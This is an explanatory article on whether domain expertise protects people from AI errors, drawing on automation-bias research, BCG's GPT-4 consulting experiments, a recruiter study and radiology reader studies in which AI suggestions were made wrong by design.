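# Does domain expertise protect people from AI errors?

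## What it means for expertise to protect against AI errors

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject of a task, such as a cardiologist's skill in reading heart traces or a recruiter's in judging applicants. It is distinct from skill in using AI, and a person can have much of one and little of the other. Studies measure domain expertise by years in the job, rank, self-rating or a test, and these measures do not always identify the same people as experts. Expertise matters for AI errors because in medicine, lending and hiring, it is common for an AI system to make a recommendation and a person who knows the field to make the final decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write that researchers and policymakers advocate this arrangement as the "last line of defense against AI failures". It works only if the person notices when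 the system is wrong.

Most electrocardiogram (ECG) machines now print a suggested diagnosis beside the trace of the heart's electrical activity, and some of these suggestions are wrong. Suppose a cardiologist and a first-year trainee read the same trace, with the same wrong diagnosis printed on it. The cardiologist may recognise the true pattern and ignore the printout, or she may recognise it but abandon her correct reading after seeing the printout. The trainee may have no idea what the trace shows, in which case the printout does no extra harm because he would have been wrong anyway. Someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether the printout misled either of them.

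In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues had fifteen junior cardiology fellows and fifteen fellows from other branches of medicine read 100 ECG traces, once with no suggested diagnosis and once with a single suggestion. The researchers deliberately made half of the suggestions wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy substantially, and the doctors' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

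### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with too little regard for evidence against it. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits long before today's AI systems. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

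Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an example of each from flying. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so despite contrary readings on other cockpit instruments. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. In the example of omission, a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that is clearly visible on the altimeter because no alert sounded.

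In both examples, instruments contradicted the automation, and Jovchevski and colleagues treat such contrary evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. A pilot who follows a bad instruction with no contrary evidence available does not show automation bias. This complicates comparisons between experts and novices. A faint shadow on a scan contradicts an AI system's all-clear only for someone who can read the shadow, so wrongly accepting the all-clear may be automation bias in a specialist but ignorance in a student.

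Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user sees it and defers to the system anyway. Domain knowledge does little to protect a specialist who doesn't look at that evidence. To resist the strong form, a specialist would also need enough confidence to overrule the system.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, measured how an imperfect aid affects vigilance. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulator while watching gauges and a map. Some had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Six other prompts contradicted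 the gauges or the map, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Yet students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because correct prompts helped them on the ordinary events, which were far more common.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same double effect with software that warns of prescribing errors. The software cut errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than with no software.

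Drawing on earlier reviews, Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that experience may reduce reliance on bad advice, though experienced users still show automation bias. Experience may also help with one kind of error but not another. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier's group in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

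Automation bias is a tendency, but experimenters can count only behaviour. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Researchers call people's reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". The two failures have different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. They disagree about cases where a person makes a mistake unprompted, the AI then gives the same wrong answer, and the person sticks with it. This counts as over-reliance under the traditional definition, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes alongside two others. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude such cases because the AI only confirmed what the person already thought, so nobody can tell whether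 the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took the traditional view, ten took Schemmer's, and two took a third. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. Much of this literature therefore provides little direct evidence about experts.

### Three claims in one word

"Expertise protects people from AI errors" can mean any of the following:

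- On the cases where the AI is wrong, experts are right more often than novices.
- Wrong advice lowers experts' accuracy by less than it lowers novices' accuracy.
- Experts using the AI make fewer errors than novices using it over all cases, including those where the AI is right.

Experts can be more accurate than novices when an AI system gives bad advice, yet lose more accuracy because of it. For example, on cases the AI gets wrong, a specialist might be right 90% of the time before seeing the advice and 60% afterwards, while a novice drops from 30% to 20%. The specialist is still right three times as often as the novice, which looks like strong protection. But the bad advice lowered the specialist's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the novice's by only 10, because the novice had little accuracy to lose.

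Something like this can happen with real readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalyses a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers caught slightly more of the easier cancers, while the six most discriminating caught fewer of the difficult ones. The analysis was exploratory and the group that did worse had only six people, but a strong reader can have more to lose from an aid than a weak one.

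The third claim needs different evidence, because an experiment made up entirely of bad advice can show who resists it but not who would make fewer mistakes in a working week, when most of the advice may be good. If Skitka had reported only the twelve events on which the monitor failed, it would have seemed to make her students perform worse. Testing the second claim requires a record of how the same people, or comparable ones, do on the same cases without the bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which very experienced radiologists outscored inexperienced ones when given wrong suggestions. That result bears directly on the first claim but doesn't show how many errors either group would make in practice.

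### Measuring the effect of bad advice

The cleanest way to separate the three is to have each person judge the case alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. If the initial answer, the advice, and the final answer can each be only right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
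| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the person |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The advice left an existing error in place |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person found the answer despite the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the person |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person refused a correction |
| Right | Right | Right | The advice confirmed a right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person abandoned a right answer that the AI shared |

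*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) uses three measures from the first four rows, where the AI is wrong. Accuracy before advice, B, is the share of those cases in which the first answer is right. Accuracy after advice is the share in which the final answer is right. The third measure is the difference between the two, which is the change associated with the bad advice. One tests the first meaning of protection by comparing experts and novices on accuracy after advice, and the second by comparing them on the difference.

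Schemmer and colleagues define two further ratios that describe what people do when they and the AI disagree. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep an initially right answer when the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch from an initially wrong answer to the right one when the AI is right. A person who never listens to the AI scores 1 on RSR and 0 on RAIR, so a high RSR can reflect either discernment or stubbornness, and RAIR is needed to distinguish them.

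B has to be measured on the cases the AI gets wrong. A specialist's general accuracy is not a substitute, because the AI's failures are not a random sample of cases. They may cluster on blurred images and unusual presentations that are hard for the specialist too. A specialist who is right 90% of the time overall might then be right only 50% of the time on these cases, which leaves expertise little room to help, however sceptical the specialist is. Alternatively, the AI may fail on cases where any trained person would see the answer at once, and B will then be higher than general accuracy suggests.

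Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment shows why this baseline matters. The experiment put 258 people recruited online into six versions of the task, which varied in complexity and in the kind of uncertainty. On the cases with misleading advice, final accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across the versions, but most of that spread was there before anyone saw the advice. Once Liu adjusted for B, the apparent effect of complexity on people's vulnerability to bad advice was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. On average, the misleading advice had moved accuracy only from 47.3% to 45.7%. A study of expertise could mislead in the same way, because experts may do better under bad advice simply because they knew more to begin with. That would be protection in the first sense, but not evidence of protection in the second.

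Two-answer designs also have drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions include no independent first judgement because the AI's recommendation is there from the start. An RSR measured in the laboratory may therefore overstate how well people will resist wrong advice at work, if they see it there before making their own judgement. When a study shows advice from the start, a comparison with unaided readers can still estimate how much bad advice lowered accuracy, but it can't identify which individual answers the advice changed.

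### A worked example

To get from these measures to the third meaning, total errors, one more number is needed: how often the AI is wrong. Let w be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, and let H be the person's unaided accuracy on the rest. Then

Error rate = w(1 − B·RSR) + (1 − w)(1 − H)(1 − RAIR)

The first term covers cases where the AI is wrong. The person then ends up right only if they were right at first and kept their answer, which happens with frequency B × RSR. The second term covers cases where the AI is right, and the person ends up wrong only if they were wrong at first and rejected the AI's correction.

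The formula assumes that nobody moves from wrong to right on bad advice, or from right to wrong on good advice, though both happen (the fourth and eighth rows of the table above). The first assumption seems to introduce little error, at least in the art and dermatology data that Liu reanalysed, where average B times average RSR is within about half a percentage point of actual accuracy after bad advice. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, whereas a hospital would treat some as more serious than others.

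The people in the next table are invented.

| | B | RSR | H | RAIR | Errors at w = 0.10 | Errors at w = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 12.1% | 9.9% |
| Novice | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 13.4% | 8.2% |

The expert is better protected than the novice under the first two meanings, whatever the AI's error rate (w). When the AI is wrong, the expert reaches the right answer in 60% of cases and the novice in 20%. Bad advice lowers the expert's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the novice's by 30. The expert makes fewer total errors than the novice when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, but more when it is wrong in 3%. Their total errors are equal at about w = 0.07.

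The reason is that the expert refuses more corrections. In every 100 cases where the AI is right, the expert starts out wrong in 15 and turns down the correction in nine of them. The novice starts out wrong in 40 but turns down only six corrections. So the expert makes three more errors than the novice per 100 pieces of good advice, and 40 fewer per 100 pieces of bad advice. But good advice is much more common. When w is 0.03, 1,000 cases contain 30 bad recommendations and 970 good ones. The expert makes 12 fewer errors than the novice on the bad ones and 29 more on the good ones.

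If the expert accepted 60% of good corrections instead of 40%, they would match the novice on good advice and make fewer errors than the novice at any w above zero, provided RSR did not fall.

Research gives some support for the direction of the invented expert's low RAIR. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) sums up earlier research as finding that experts tend to under-rely on advice and novices to over-rely, though the "experts" in its own experiment are people who rate themselves highly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that expert players of a question-answering game under-relied in 3.9% of opportunities and over-relied in 1.7%. The values in the table are made up, however, and with other values the order might never reverse.

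At w = 0.10, the AI alone errs in 10% of cases, which is less often than the expert and the AI together. Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" only when a person improves on what the AI would have done alone. This expert does so only when the AI is wrong in more than about 13% of cases, and the novice only when it is wrong in more than about 23%. An expert can therefore outperform a novice whenever the AI is wrong and still make the AI's output worse overall.

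Experimenters choose w, and their choice can change the result. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a classifier that was right 86% of the time. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations of the advice, participants had an RSR of about 72% and a RAIR of about 30%, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% before advice to 53.9% after it. If w were 0.14, the classifier's real error rate, and participants were equally good at judging the reviews it got right and the ones it got wrong, the formula would give an accuracy of about 65%, a gain of about nine points instead of a slight loss.

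That calculation assumes people's habits stay the same as the AI improves, but those habits may change. Romeo and Conti note that more accurate automation can increase trust and, with it, automation bias. In the chess data that Liu reanalysed, people whose AI adviser abruptly got worse lost most of their accuracy before partly adapting. If a run of good advice lowered the invented expert's RSR from 0.75 to 0.50, the expert would err in 14.1% of cases at w = 0.10, more often than the novice.

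## Field experiments with consultants and recruiters

People may treat AI advice more carefully when a bonus or their reputation depends on the result. In two field experiments, professionals did tasks from their own trade and had something to gain from getting them right. One was run inside a consulting firm, and the other with recruiters hired through an online marketplace.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

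Boston Consulting Group (BCG) is a management consulting firm that hires about 1% of its applicants. In May and June 2023, 758 of its consultants took part in an experiment with GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. It first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026.

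The "frontier" in the title separates tasks where AI assistance improves people's work from tasks where it makes their work worse. The researchers call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. A consultant who has just seen GPT-4 segment a market sensibly has little reason to expect it to choose the wrong brand to invest in.

In the experiment, 385 consultants were randomly assigned to a product-development exercise that suited GPT-4, and 373 to a business case designed to make it fail. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, as a baseline. They then did the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. Consultants who made an honest effort earned a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, unless they were in the bottom 5% of performers. Supervisors learned who was in the top 20%.

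In the exercise that suited GPT-4, consultants invented a shoe and planned its launch in 18 steps. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster and scored roughly 30% higher for quality. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports that every 10% of divergence from GPT-4's text was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in quality. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that scepticism lowered the quality of work on a task GPT-4 did well.

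The other case resembled those BCG uses in job interviews. A fictional company had separate brands for men, women and children, and its chief executive wanted to know which to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. In an invented example, the figures might show one brand growing fastest while a manager mentions that the growth came from a single order that won't recur. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when a user gave it only the instructions, the figures and the interviews. The researchers pretested and revised the tasks several times to place them on the intended side of the frontier.

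Graders marked each recommendation right or wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer also gave each recommendation a score out of 10 for coherence and persuasiveness.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Coherence score | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

With the two GPT-4 groups combined, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than the 84.5% without AI. The published abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%, the figure Candelon and colleagues give.

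The overview took about 30 minutes and, for this case, included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning against relying on it heavily. Consultants who had the overview were right about 10 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone, and they finished almost five minutes sooner. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that the overview did harm, but much better evidence that a warning and half an hour of practice did not solve the problem.

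GPT-4 also made wrong answers read better. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, it raised the coherence score by about 1.4 to 1.8 points. Adding that to the unaided average for wrong answers gives a score of about 7, compared with 6 for right answers written without AI. A manager who judged the memos by how well they were argued could easily have preferred the wrong ones. Many participants told BCG informally that they found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing.

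### What the case shows about expertise

The consultants were working in their own field, and most of those without AI solved the case, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the fall in accuracy. Access to GPT-4 led some consultants who knew enough to solve the case to get it wrong.

About 65% of the consultants who used GPT-4 still gave the right answer to a case that GPT-4 got wrong on its first attempt. If everyone who would have failed alone also failed with GPT-4, then about 77% of those who would have succeeded alone still succeeded. This estimate is rough because the consultants gave no answer before using GPT-4, and some may have reached the right answer by challenging GPT-4's first one. The experiment included no novices, so it is unknown whether they would have lost more or less accuracy than the consultants.

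The choice of case also contributed to the size of the drop in accuracy. The researchers wanted a problem that consultants would excel at and GPT-4 would do poorly on, so unaided accuracy was high by design and had a lot of room to fall.

Two results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* show that stronger consultants did better on the main case, but not whether GPT-4 harmed them less. Consultants who had solved the baseline task were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main case, and those who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to solve it than their colleagues. These are average differences across all three conditions, including the one without AI, and stronger consultants would do better even if GPT-4 harmed everyone equally.

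An average gap of 11 points between strong and weak consultants does not show whether skill reduced the harm from GPT-4. If the gap was 11 points in every condition, GPT-4 harmed both groups equally. If the gap was one point without AI and 16 points with it, the average would still be about 11 points, because two-thirds of the consultants had GPT-4, but skill would have protected people from most of the harm. Telling these cases apart requires an interaction test, which checks whether GPT-4's effect varied with skill. The main tables contain no such test, and nobody appears to have published one since.

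The closest evidence is a breakdown by baseline proficiency from Candelon and colleagues. They found harm at every level and say that GPT-4's effects tended to be larger for weaker performers. Among the top-ranked consultants, those with GPT-4 did 17% worse, compared with 23% for the whole sample, which hints at partial protection. However, the breakdown has no margins of error, and they do not explain how they ranked people on a baseline task that graders marked only right or wrong.

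The participants' range of experience was also narrow. About half had been at BCG for no more than a year, and the researchers caution that senior managers might respond differently. Because everyone assigned the task outside the frontier worked on the same case, the experiment cannot show how GPT-4 would affect consultants' total errors.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a second BCG experiment, in 2024, in which consultants attempted data-science tasks outside their skills. As in 2023, the tasks were designed so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone. Of the 487 consultants in the main analysis, some had ChatGPT and training in its use, while the others had training in ordinary web resources. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on a coding task, 20 higher on a statistics task and 18 higher on a prediction task. AI thus helped people who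 could do little of the work without it, whereas in 2023 it had hurt people who could do the job. The tasks also differed in other ways. ChatGPT was a useful guide to many of the steps in the 2024 tasks, and the coding score gave credit for each correct step.

Some related knowledge helped. With ChatGPT, consultants who could already code came within about five points of BCG's data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. Daniel Sack, one of the researchers, credited the habit of breaking a problem into testable parts, which he thinks coding teaches (BCG, 2024).

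Using ChatGPT did not teach consultants where it fails. Before and after the tasks, consultants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. Those who used ChatGPT ended up worse at this than the control group, and too confident in what ChatGPT could do. Wiles and colleagues had expected them to become better at it than the control group.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The BCG experiments compared people with and without AI. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, also varied how good the AI was. He hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience in human resources (HR), to screen 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's mathematics score.

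Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with AI learned from the instructions how accurate their system was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback after each, and then judged 32 without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

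The figures below come from adding Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

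Dell'Acqua's main finding, that recruiters with the 85% system were less accurate than those with the 75% system, rests on weak evidence. The gap in the share of correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is borderline significant only on the score that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The estimates are also slightly better for recruiters with good AI than for those with no AI, contrary to some retellings of the study.

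The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds, or 50%, longer on each application than those without AI, though they did not open significantly more sections. Recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those without AI. It is therefore at least as likely that the 75% system's known faults made recruiters slow down as that the 85% system made them less attentive.

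Accuracy barely differed between recruiters using the two systems, even though attention did. Recruiters with the worse system seem to have resisted more of its errors but also rejected more of its good advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Each decision was a yes or a no, so the rates of agreement and accuracy together imply roughly how recruiters treated right and wrong advice. With the 85%-accurate system, they accepted about half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. For the 75%-accurate system, the same arithmetic gives about 5% and 30%, respectively. The direction of the change makes sense, but the 5% is hard to believe, since recruiters working alone were wrong 28% of the time, and it shifts a lot if the system's accuracy was a little above or below 75%.

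Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the 75% system almost entirely to experienced recruiters. Compared with similar recruiters who had no AI, those who said they had considerable HR experience gained 3.1 points in accuracy, and the rest gained 0.4. With the near-perfect system, experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points versus 16.8). He argues that experienced people are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is almost always right.

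This account is plausible and fits the idea that experts resist good advice as well as bad, but the data hardly test it. Dell'Acqua does not report whether the two groups differed significantly from each other. The less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, or about 12 in each condition. The two groups' gains from the 75% system differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.1. Less experienced recruiters also slowed down almost as much as experienced ones when they had that system, by 9 seconds compared with 11. Recruiters rated their own experience, and the two groups differed only slightly in skill at this task. Without AI, the experienced recruiters were right 73.2% of the time and the others 69.9%.

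Collins (2024) criticizes the study in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointing out that the 85% system alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by about 11 points. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the instructions described the two systems with different words ("a few mistakes" and "some mistakes") as well as different numbers, so it is unclear what recruiters were reacting to. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

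Collins's remedy suits a task with one measurable criterion on which the AI is better than the person. It would have made results much worse at BCG, because GPT-4 alone tended to get the case wrong and unaided consultants usually got it right. An employer who doesn't know which kind of task comes next can't treat either experiment's result as a general rule.

### How better AI can get less scrutiny

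Dell'Acqua's explanation for declining attention does not require anyone to be lazy. In his mathematical model, a recruiter gains 1 for a right decision and can pay a cost, C, to study the application, which always reveals the right answer. The machine sends a signal, s, between 0 and 1, and higher values suggest a better candidate. Its precision is a, and the share of suitable candidates is p. After seeing the signal, the recruiter believes that the candidate is suitable with probability

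P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter studies the application only if P lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the machine's advice looks so likely to be right that checking it isn't worth the effort. Greater precision pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter leaves more applications unchecked, and the machine is wrong about a few of those.

With half the candidates suitable and C = 0.1, the model gives these results:

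| Machine's accuracy | Advice accepted unchecked | Machine's errors caught | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 89% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 84% | 81% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 97% | 76% | 0.2% |

As the machine becomes more accurate, the recruiter catches a steadily smaller share of its errors. Between 75% and 85% accuracy, the decline in checking outweighs the machine's improvement, so the final error rate rises. Above 85%, the machine makes so few errors that the final error rate falls, even though the recruiter misses a larger share of them.

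In this model, expertise could lower C, the effort of checking, because someone who knows the field can assess an application faster. If C fell to 0.05, the final error rate with the 85% machine would drop from 1.6% to 0.6%. But the recruiter would still accept 38% of the machine's advice without checking it, and knowledge of the field would make no difference in those cases.

In the model, checking always gives the right answer, so distrusting the machine can only improve decisions. This leaves out the main way scepticism does damage, which is that real recruiters can check and still get it wrong. Recruiters with the near-perfect system knew it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overrode it in about 15% of cases, and nearly all of those decisions were mistakes.

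The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now outdated, and a current model might solve the BCG case at the first attempt. Nobody appears to have rerun either experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. There is better evidence on how much the models have improved. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested them on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases, using an automated grader to compare the answers with instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88% of the grading criteria and GPT-5.4 met 87%. OpenAI's models had improved by about 23 percentage points in two years, and fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all three leading models in the test.

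Even so, the two best models each gave a complete answer to only about half the questions. Users of such models will less often get a wrong recommendation, as in the BCG case, and more often get a good analysis with something missing. Omissions may be harder to catch, because nothing looks false and the user has to know what should have been there. If Dell'Acqua's model is roughly right, users will also have less reason to look for omissions when the rest of the answer is good.

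Mollick, one of the researchers on the BCG experiment, gives an example of such a gap in *The Shape of AI* (2025), where he argues that the frontier has moved outward but is still jagged. In two days, a team used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed syntheses of medical evidence. The system was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, and Mollick thinks dealing with them takes someone who knows how such research is done.

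## Image readers shown wrong suggestions by design

Neither field experiment compared beginners with people decades into their careers. Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images, can easily make this comparison because trainees and senior specialists can look at the same scans. If the researchers also decide in advance which AI suggestions will be wrong, everyone sees the same errors, so one group can't do better just because it had easier cases or a more accurate AI.

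Planting errors also saves time. If a real system is wrong about 3% of scans, a radiologist has to read about 400 to see 12 mistakes, whereas researchers can plant 12 in a set of 40. The test is less realistic, though, because the researchers choose how frequently errors appear and often what they look like.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what appeared to be a new AI system. The system was fake, and the researchers had chosen its suggestions. Its screen looked like a real product's and could display a heat map over the image.

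The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Categories 1 and 2 mean the mammogram is normal or shows something harmless. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another scan within months. Categories 4 and 5 mean suspicious and highly suspicious, and usually lead to a biopsy. Category 0 is for incomplete examinations, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. Mistaking a category 2 mammogram for a category 4 can lead to a needless biopsy, and the opposite mistake can leave a cancer undetected.

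The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40 they rated.

| Experience | Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

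The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as inexperienced readers. That is protection in the first sense, and it is unlikely to be due to chance in which readers took part. The 95% confidence intervals, estimated from the spread between readers, are about 34% to 57% for the very experienced group and about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group. Moderately experienced readers were right only five percentage points more often than inexperienced ones.

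When the suggested category was correct, beginners rejected it for a wrong one about 20% of the time, and the most experienced radiologists did so about 18% of the time. So the experienced radiologists' resistance to bad suggestions does not look like a general habit of ignoring the machine.

Beginners were the most biased by wrong suggestions when the suggested category was too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that beginners were also less confident in their own ratings. This may help explain why the suggestions swayed them more.

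The reported figures do not isolate the harm done by wrong suggestions. The press release describes experienced radiologists' accuracy as falling from 82% to 45.5%, but the two figures come from different mammograms, the first set shown with right suggestions and the second with wrong ones. The abstract reports no unaided reading of the same images. The gap therefore combines the help from right suggestions, the harm from wrong ones and any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

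The published percentages don't show whether experience gave protection in the second sense. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own and the very experienced ones 76%, wrong suggestions lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 points, and experience gave no such protection. If both groups would have rated 70% correctly, the inexperienced radiologists lost twice as many points as the very experienced ones.

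### Brain scans read with and without AI

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did collect an unaided reading. Nine radiologists checked 20 scans for cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. They read every scan once with an AI system's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart so that their memories of the first reading would fade.

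Ten of the scans carried at least one false mark from commercial software that an outpatient practice in Munich uses routinely. Kim and colleagues searched the practice's records for scans on which the software had marked something harmless, and two senior neuroradiologists checked the answers. Five of the false marks were on loops in a blood vessel, three on the funnel-shaped beginnings of small arteries and two on tiny branches. The software had made these mistakes in actual use, but the researchers decided how many to include.

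Three readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Before starting, they saw five examples of correct marks. The researchers told them to look at the software's marks before the original images, but did not tell them how many marks would be false.

Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). The table covers the places the software falsely marked, with 30 ratings for each group.

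| Experience | "Certainly absent" without AI | "Certainly absent" with AI | Follow-up MRIs recommended without AI | Follow-up MRIs recommended with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

All three groups had nearly the same baseline performance, so the neuroradiologists can't have resisted the wrong suggestions better merely because they already knew more about these arteries. This is direct evidence for protection in the second sense, which the mammography figures cannot provide.

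However, each group had only three readers, all looking at the same ten false marks, so one unusually careful neuroradiologist could account for much of the result. The unchanged 63.3% is a total, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The residents' drop is also less alarming than it looks, because a resident who moves from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" is less certain but hasn't made a wrong diagnosis. If ratings of 3 and 4 count as finding an aneurysm, the residents' specificity (how often they correctly cleared a patient without one) fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise in follow-up scans is stronger evidence of harm, since the residents' false alarms would have led to twelve more MRIs.

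The software also helped the residents the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The two more experienced groups found at least 94% either way. Teaching residents to distrust the marks might therefore prevent some needless scans but cause them to miss some aneurysms.

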